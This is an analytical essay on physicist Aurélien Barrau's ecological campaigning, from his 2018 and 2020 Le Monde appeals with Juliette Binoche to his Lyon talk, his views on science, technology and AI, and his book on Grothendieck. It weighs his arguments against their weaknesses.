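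Barrau also relied on people he already knew for many of the list's scientific and philosophical signatures. His co-authors Carlo Rovelli, Julien Grain and Jean-Luc Nancy signed, as did Cécile Renault, who had worked with him on the infrared background, and Hélène Cixous, whose writing he had long admired.

### A video and a book

On 25 September the online video outlet Brut released *Interview with Aurélien Barrau on climate change* (2018). Its summary describes 200 prominent artists and scientists as having joined "his call" and does not mention Binoche. So three weeks after the tribune appeared, at least one outlet was presenting it as Barrau's own. Barrau had been giving public lectures for two decades, so he needed no training for this kind of work.

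The book followed on 2 May 2019, when Michel Lafon, a general publisher, released *Le plus grand défi de l'histoire de l'humanité* (Barrau, 2019) as a 143-page paperback. Some bibliographies wrongly credit it to Dunod, which publishes most of his science books, and date it to 2018. The book goes further than the appeal. Its central claim is that a transition will not be enough and people need a revolution, which Barrau calls almost good news. In an expanded edition (Barrau, 2020), he analysed why people oppose ecological thinking and suggested new forms of resistance. An Italian publisher also reprinted the appeal and its full list of signatories in Barrau's *L'appello*.

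### Against a return to normal

*Le Monde* published a second tribune by Binoche and Barrau on 6 May 2020, a few days before France began to lift its first Covid-19 lockdown. Binoche and Barrau (2020) called the pandemic a tragedy, but one that invited people to face essential questions. They argued that a pandemic, however serious, is limited, whereas the consequences of a global ecological collapse would be beyond measure. They therefore found it unthinkable to go back to normal.

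The 2018 text lists kinds of damage and asks governments to stop them. The 2020 text blames consumerism, which it says has led people to deny the value of life itself, in plants, in animals and in a great many human beings. It calls the problem systemic and says "adjustments" are no longer enough. It also brings in social inequality, and asks citizens as well as leaders to rethink their goals, values and economies. Neither text proposes measures, and a call to overhaul values is even harder to turn into law than a call to put the environment first.

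The new list of about 200 names was more international and carried more scientific prestige. Twenty Nobel laureates signed: ten in chemistry, seven in physics, two in medicine, and the economist Muhammad Yunus, who won the peace prize. Two winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, also signed. Other signatories included established campaigners such as Naomi Klein, Vandana Shiva and Paul Watson, as well as Hulot, whose resignation had prompted the first appeal.

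The total number of natural scientists and mathematicians rose from 21 to 35, but only five of them specialised in the climate, the oceans or living species, down from eight in 2018. None of the laureates had won the prize for work on climate or biodiversity. Their names show that eminent scientists shared Barrau's alarm, but add little expert support to his account of the damage.

The celebrities brought attention to the letter. *Stars and scientists call for world not to 'go back to normal'* (AFP, 2020) opened with Madonna and Robert De Niro and mentioned the Nobel laureates after them. Common Dreams (2020), an American news site, reproduced a message from the United Nations' biodiversity account on Twitter urging people to read the letter. It is much harder to tell whether this attention changed any policy.

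### "Why do we do nothing?"

His talk in Lyon in June 2022 shows how far his campaign had moved by then. The Shift Project, a French think tank that promotes a low-carbon economy, had invited him and chosen the question in the talk's title. Barrau answered that people might already be doing too much. He called his hosts friends and allies but spent most of the talk on what he thought they had got wrong.

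He began with their focus on the climate. He called warming a symptom and argued that the sixth mass extinction would still be under way without it, because pollution, building on open land and the loss of wild places do at least as much harm. When people flatten a place full of life to build a supermarket car park, he argued, it hardly matters whether the bulldozers run on solar power, nuclear power or oil. He had just visited a mountain area, invited by people defending it, and he thought the real misfortune there was the ski industry rather than the lack of snow. Developers had built resorts with 35,000 beds for 150 inhabitants.

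This is a fair objection to a campaign focused only on carbon, although one of his examples weakens it. He listed ocean acidification among the harms separate from warming, but carbon dioxide causes both, so the emission cuts he played down would reduce acidification.

Barrau knew that his audience wanted practical advice, but he declined to give it. He said that others had already listed the ways out and the world was still in the same position. He argued that cutting emissions was necessary but pointless as long as people kept the same values and the same idea of what is real. He said he did not know how to change those. As a start, he borrowed a suggestion that the cartoonist Gébé had made in the 1970s, that everyone stop everything and think.

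His reason for giving no list is weak. In the same talk he praised graphs by Jean-Marc Jancovici, the engineer most closely associated with the Shift Project, which show no link between the decisions of UN climate conferences and actual emissions. Those graphs fit his view that practical measures cannot work without new values, but they fit equally well with the simpler view that governments agreed to measures and did not carry them out. His answer is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 appeal, in which he had demanded immediate action from governments. By 2022 he doubted that it was right to "move on to concrete things" and find budgets for them.

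He offered examples of a different way of living: reading a book instead of using a social network, exploring what is close by instead of taking a photogenic trip across the world, and eating a meal that caused no pain instead of meat. He had left social media himself by then. He presented none of these changes as a sacrifice, and asked whether anyone would really lose by them. That is a good question for a well-off audience in Lyon, but it is less useful to someone who drives to work because there is no bus.

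### His authority and his politics

Barrau signed the 2018 appeal as an astrophysicist, with the Institut universitaire de France listed after his name. His research on black holes and cosmic rays gives him no expertise in ecology, and he claimed none in Lyon. He said there that as a man, a Westerner, a physicist and a rich person by world standards, he was among those least well placed to lecture others, and that the same was true of everyone else in the room. He told the engineers and researchers present that they were "the problem" in this catastrophe, not the elite.

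His view of science is a better defence than this modesty. If science cannot determine what people should want, ecologists have no special authority over a society's priorities either, and Barrau may argue about them like any other citizen. This defence does not cover his factual claims. He told the audience that people had destroyed two thirds of insect populations in a few years, and two thirds of wild mammal and freshwater fish populations in a few decades, but gave no source for either figure. He depends on specialists for such facts, and listeners have to check with them.

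When the audience applauded Barrau for saying that he was not afraid to frighten people, he asked them to stop. He explained that saying this was much easier for him than for the elected politicians who had spoken earlier, that his remark was somewhat hypocritical, and that he would not have made it in their place.

France held legislative elections that month, but he gave no advice on voting. He agreed that the timescales of ecological problems do not match the political calendar, and complained that governments create the illusion of a transition that does not exist. Quarrels on the left and far left irritated him because he thought people who wanted much the same thing did each other more damage than the far right did them. He treated capitalism as one symptom of a deeper system of values, so his view differs from that of people on the left who see capitalism as the root cause.

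He was bolder about breaking rules, though seldom specific. He quoted the Swiss sociologist Jean Ziegler's view that nobody has ever managed to reform a system of oppression such as slavery or feudalism, and that people have to bring it down. Barrau found this violent but believed it. He also cited the idea that refusing to work, in the capitalist sense, would be the most rational way to make the system collapse. He told the engineers that when a game's rules make everyone lose, they should cheat or refuse to play. This goes beyond the usual form of civil disobedience, in which people openly break a particular law to get it changed. Barrau did not name a law to break or a change that would satisfy him.

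In 2023 he spoke at Beyond Growth, a conference at the European Parliament on economies that do not depend on growth. The conference's speaker notes list his posts in Grenoble and call him an "ecological activist" whose research highlights the link between humans and animals. That description of his research fits his books far better than his physics. In *Trahison par fidélité*, Barrau (2026) wrote about the mathematician Alexandre Grothendieck. He had earlier reminded his audience in Lyon that Grothendieck called half a century ago for an end to scientific research as people then practised it.

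## What does he argue about science, technology and AI, and how do critics answer?

Barrau accepts most of what scientists report about the world, but he objects to people treating science as an authority on what to value and using it mainly to build more machines. The first objection goes back to his short book on scientific truth, published two years before he became a campaigner, and the second has grown sharper since then.

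### Truth in the sciences

Barrau wrote *De la vérité dans les sciences* for readers with no background in physics or philosophy, and added a chapter on science and the ecological catastrophe to the third edition. He warns in the prologue that the theory of knowledge is outside his specialities in both astrophysics and philosophy, and that the book gives few answers. He expects to annoy some readers because he defends neither scientism, which treats science as the measure of all knowledge, nor the lax view that any arbitrary opinion is acceptable.

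Barrau starts with the habit of calling something "scientific" to cut a discussion short. He thinks that in France being scientific means above all being Cartesian, so he takes Descartes as his test case. He calls the *Meditations* a masterpiece, but Descartes also supposed that animals were machines without reason or a soul, and Barrau thinks one look into a dog's eyes should have changed his mind. In his view, Descartes was so absorbed in pure thought that he lost sight of what he was thinking about, a mistake scientists try to learn not to make. The dog is a poor refutation, since a Cartesian could answer that a well-made machine would look back in the same way. But the example shows that Barrau looks to science for attention to the world more than for certainty.

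Barrau finds science hard to define. Galileo thought nature was written in mathematics, and Barrau agrees that mathematics is often central to physics, but most of the human sciences do without algebra and calculus. He suspects that the sciences share some aims, though even that is debatable, while their methods differ enormously.

Barrau asks whether science can discover "the" truth or only provisional and partial truths. In his 2022 talk in Lyon, he used life expectancy as an example. If someone calculates it correctly, he said, the result is a fact and not a social construction. But somebody chose to count one species out of seven million, to ignore how those lives were lived, to take an average where inequalities are huge, and to treat a single number as informative about such a complicated question. In his view, scientists can be right or wrong once they have settled on their categories,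 but they have to choose those categories themselves.

This is not relativism in the usual sense, in which a claim is true only for the people who believe it. The charge applies better to other things he says. In Lyon he took from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman the idea that one world seen through different prisms is no longer quite the same world. Goodman called his own position a tightly restrained kind of relativism. Bair, a sympathetic reader, reports that for Barrau science is one narrative among others. If so, Barrau needs a way to choose between narratives, because people who deny that wildlife is collapsing have one too, and he plainly thinks they are wrong. In the life expectancy example he chooses by evidence, so his relativism is confined to some of his phrasing and doesn't extend to how he handles facts.

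Barrau's campaign depends on facts that only science can establish, such as extinction rates and ocean acidity, so one might object that he undermines his own case when he questions science's authority. In Lyon he told the engineers not to approach the catastrophe as scientists, and doubted that science was entitled to give an objective account of it. Later in the talk he called the situation perfectly clear. He also read out the news that Antarctic glaciers were melting faster than ever. Researchers track that melting largely with satellites, which need rockets to reach orbit, yet he criticized rockets harshly too.

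Barrau partly answered this himself. He granted that science had an undeniable role, as one among others, and admitted that he sometimes told other audiences the opposite, so he meant the remark partly as a provocation. His serious point, which he also makes about animal suffering and which goes back to David Hume, is that people cannot decide what to do from facts alone. That is right, but they still need facts to act on what they decide. Someone who has decided to save insects, for example, has to find out which pesticides kill them.

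### Why cleaner technology would not be enough

Barrau called for a revolution in the title of another short book, *Il faut une révolution politique, poétique et philosophique* (a political, poetic and philosophical revolution is needed). In Lyon he explained why he thought engineering could not replace such a revolution.

Barrau starts from a popular definition of energy as the capacity to change our surroundings, and argues that what people do with that capacity matters more than where it comes from. At present, he said, they use it largely to wreck the seabed, clear forests, build roads and dam rivers, and clean energy would power the same activities. He asked his audience to imagine that nuclear fusion worked and gave them almost unlimited clean energy. Without a change in values, he thought, this "would really be the end", because people would build more roads, ski lifts, rockets and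 cruise ships, and would have multiplied their power to destroy.

He borrowed a comparison from the French speaker Arthur Keller, who likens cutting emissions to taking paracetamol for a headache caused by a tumour. Barrau therefore did not care, he said, where energy came from, although he found the Shift Project's case for nuclear power defensible apart from problems such as the technology's links with nuclear weapons. He hoped that no engineer in the room would find a way to make rockets greener and cheaper.

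Barrau was wrong to call emission cuts pointless while people keep the same values, because clean technology reduces harm even if it doesn't solve the underlying problem. He himself said that pollution causes 800,000 early deaths in Europe each year. Much of that pollution comes from burning fuel, so cleaner energy would prevent many of those deaths. He also granted that machines could obviously help with medical problems and in other circumstances.

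The fusion example rests on a prediction about how people would use the extra energy. The worry is reasonable, since cheap energy has often led people to use more of it. But they could also use it to produce fresh water or to grow food on less land, and Barrau conceded that not all energy goes to destruction. He also dismissed the idea that economies can grow without more ecological damage as a bad joke. That is too strong for carbon, since France, Germany and the United Kingdom have all cut their emissions over the past two decades while their economies grew, even counting the goods they import. He is more convincing about habitats, where his point about bulldozers holds. His argument is a good answer to people who think decarbonising is enough, but it gives little reason to oppose decarbonising.

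Barrau also complained that people who develop technology have stopped asking what it is for. He quoted a character in the television series *Salvation* who says innovation is about "why not" instead of "why". Barrau joked that by this logic, because he could insult his audience, he had to. But the character never claimed that being able to do something obliges us to do it. That objection doesn't answer Barrau's broader question, which is why we should change the environment so drastically when evolution has already fitted us to it. But evolution fitted us to reproduce, not to be comfortable. For most of history, close to half of all children died before adulthood, and it took medicine, sanitation and a good deal of engineering to change that. Barrau did not want to get rid of all engineers, but he told those in the room to ask themselves whether they should remain engineers.

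Artificial intelligence was one of his examples. A few days earlier he had attended a panel whose speakers admitted that AI data centres used a great deal of energy and wanted to make them greener. He thought they had skipped the question of what AI was for. He listed targeted advertising that makes people buy more, recommendations that show flat-earthers only flat-earth videos, programs that read CVs and make recruits more alike, and a financial system run by programs that even their designers no longer understand. He accepted that AI would probably help with some medical diagnoses, and asked for an overall weighing of benefits and risks, which he did not attempt. He did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI. His remark about finance comes closest, but it does not address whether anyone could stop the programs. He said this in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT,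 and dated statements from later years are hard to find. The blogger eghone, in *iA, don't get the debate wrong*, quotes an undated passage by "Aurélien Barreau" with the same examples, plus algorithms that choose people's friends and lovers. It sounds like him, but the attribution is uncertain.

### *L'Hypothèse K*

According to Bair, Barrau argues in *L'Hypothèse K* (Barrau, 2023), an essay on science and the ecological catastrophe, that society expects science to supply stronger machines, more efficient algorithms and inventions to repair the planet, although this reliance on technology helped cause the damage. He finds science too utilitarian and too closely tied to industry and performance.

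Bair notes that Barrau never gives the K in the title a single explicit definition, and reads it as a symbol for an unknown, like a letter in an equation, that stands for the radical change we need. A medical meaning seems more likely. French doctors write K as shorthand for cancer, and the publisher's description of the 2024 paperback includes the phrase "cancer technologique". Barrau had also used Keller's tumour in Lyon. On this reading, the hypothesis is that technology grows through society as a cancer grows through a body, so more technology feeds the disease. But the comparison fits badly with his willingness, elsewhere, to keep machines that help doctors, since a tumour has no useful part.

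According to the paperback's description, Barrau aims to "de-imperialise" science and to inhabit it poetically. Bair explains the second aim by comparing him with Cédric Villani, who holds that beauty and elegance already guide mathematicians. Barrau instead looks outside science, and wants scientists to listen to poetry, philosophy and other ways of experiencing the world. He hopes this will make them humbler and more aware of the effects of their work, and that they will help change what people value.

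In Lyon, Barrau said that a poet handles rigour better than anyone but has to reinvent everything with each sentence, and he laughed off the idea that poetry means lying by a river and looking at flowers. Similarly, he said theoretical physicists should look for new concepts that would change our relation to reality, rather than all retrain as inventors of clean machines.

He also wanted Europeans to learn from other cultures. He called it a racist lie to say that destroying nature is human nature, because that treats the modern West as the only culture there has ever been. His main example was ancient Egypt, where the word *maât* covered justice, balance and rightness. He said that two centuries of digging had turned up no gallows and no prison there. That picture is too favourable, since an Egyptian papyrus lists people who had fled from a "Great Prison" at Thebes, and Egyptian courts could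 order impalement. He also said that people had destroyed two thirds of the world's trees over several millennia, and some of that clearing happened long before modern industry. He is right that cultures have treated nature very differently, but the West is not the only one that has done great damage.

A poetic revolution also gives a government no specific measures to enact. In Lyon, Barrau replied that questions about desire and reality were more concrete than talk of virtuous taxes and sustainable growth. Bair describes him as a defender of degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of production and consumption. That could at least become a policy if he said what should shrink and who should go without. He seems to assume that values have to change before laws can do much. The history of animal protection in France, which he and Louis Schweitzer told in their book, suggests that the two can change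 together. The first law came when few people thought animals had rights, and each law made the next easier to imagine.

### Grothendieck's question

In 2026 Barrau published *Trahir par fidélité* ("to betray out of loyalty"), a book about the mathematician Alexandre Grothendieck. Grothendieck rebuilt much of algebraic geometry in the 1960s, then went further than Barrau has by leaving research at the height of his powers. The advance notice describes the book, which the publisher had announced as *Trahison par fidélité*, as an inspired and political biography of a man who chose to break with the scientific community. The title probably means that Grothendieck left that community to stay true to what had drawn him to it.

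Grothendieck gave the best-known statement of his reasons in a talk on 27 January 1972 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* (Grothendieck, 1972), he told several hundred physicists and technicians that he had been asking colleagues why they did research. Most had trouble answering. Those who did answer said they enjoyed it, or that it was their job.

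Neither answer satisfied him. He argued that society would not spend large sums just to amuse a few scientists, and that most scientists did not enjoy their work anyway. They had to keep publishing to get a post, be promoted and then stay competitive. He concluded that brilliant people enjoyed themselves at the expense of average ones, and admitted that he was among those who had not noticed. He also argued that because society treated scientific knowledge as the only real kind, nearly everyone outside science came to feel that they knew nothing. He therefore thought that even the purest research was extremely harmful in the society of his time.

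He had first stopped because problems of human survival seemed more urgent. He said his mathematical knowledge had not helped him once in two years of work on them, although his fame got him invited to universities where he could talk about them. He and his friends had first thought that more scientific knowledge, more widely shared, would lead to a solution, but they now expected one only from a change of civilisation.

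Like Grothendieck, Barrau holds that no reform inside the present system will be enough, and that new techniques cannot supply what is missing. But Grothendieck also gave a timescale, expecting industrial civilisation to disappear within perhaps ten, twenty or thirty years, or one or two generations. More than fifty years later, it is much larger. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who feels sure that collapse is close, though it does not show that industrial civilisation can last.

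Barrau's remark in Lyon that Grothendieck had invited people to stop research as then practised is open to question. In *Quelques corrections à un entretien de Jean-Pierre Bourguignon*, the mathematician Laurent Lafforgue rejects a similar claim by another mathematician, because the title of the talk is a question and no known text by Grothendieck urges his colleagues to give up mathematics. Lafforgue reads the talk as a call to reflect and to question false certainties. The transcript supports this reading. Grothendieck said that he did not intend to offer a theory of "antiscience", and he mentioned the possibility of an entirely different scientific practice. Barrau's "as practised" is close to this, but "invited to stop" is still too strong. It is understandable that people remember the talk this way, since Grothendieck had himself stopped research and was telling his listeners that their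 work did harm.

The book is full of admiration for Grothendieck. A reader's blog post, *Pedicabo ego vos et irrumabo* (2026), quotes Barrau calling him an angel, a poet, a saint and a martyr. Barrau writes that ordinary mathematicians sometimes struggle from the valley to a summit, while Grothendieck flew from one peak to the next. This is odd praise for a man who told CERN that the cult of brilliance crushed everyone else. Barrau does know that side of him, and tells how Grothendieck once improvised a shorter, more elegant proof in front of a speaker's audience, then bitterly regretted humiliating a colleague.

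Grothendieck acted on his doubts about research, so it is fair to ask why Barrau, who shares many of them, carries on. *Aurélien Barrau: poetry as a solution to the ecological crisis?* (2024), the notice for a public discussion in Geneva, lists him as director of the Grenoble centre for theoretical physics, and he still publishes in physics journals. His answer in Lyon was that scientists have skills that are worth something but must know how to derail them. That is a coherent reason to stay, and it could be right even if he fails to live by it. But the new kind of research is hard to find in his own work. His recent proposal to detect gravitational waves with a magnet and a metal cavity is good, ordinary physics, similar to what he did long before he called for a revolution.
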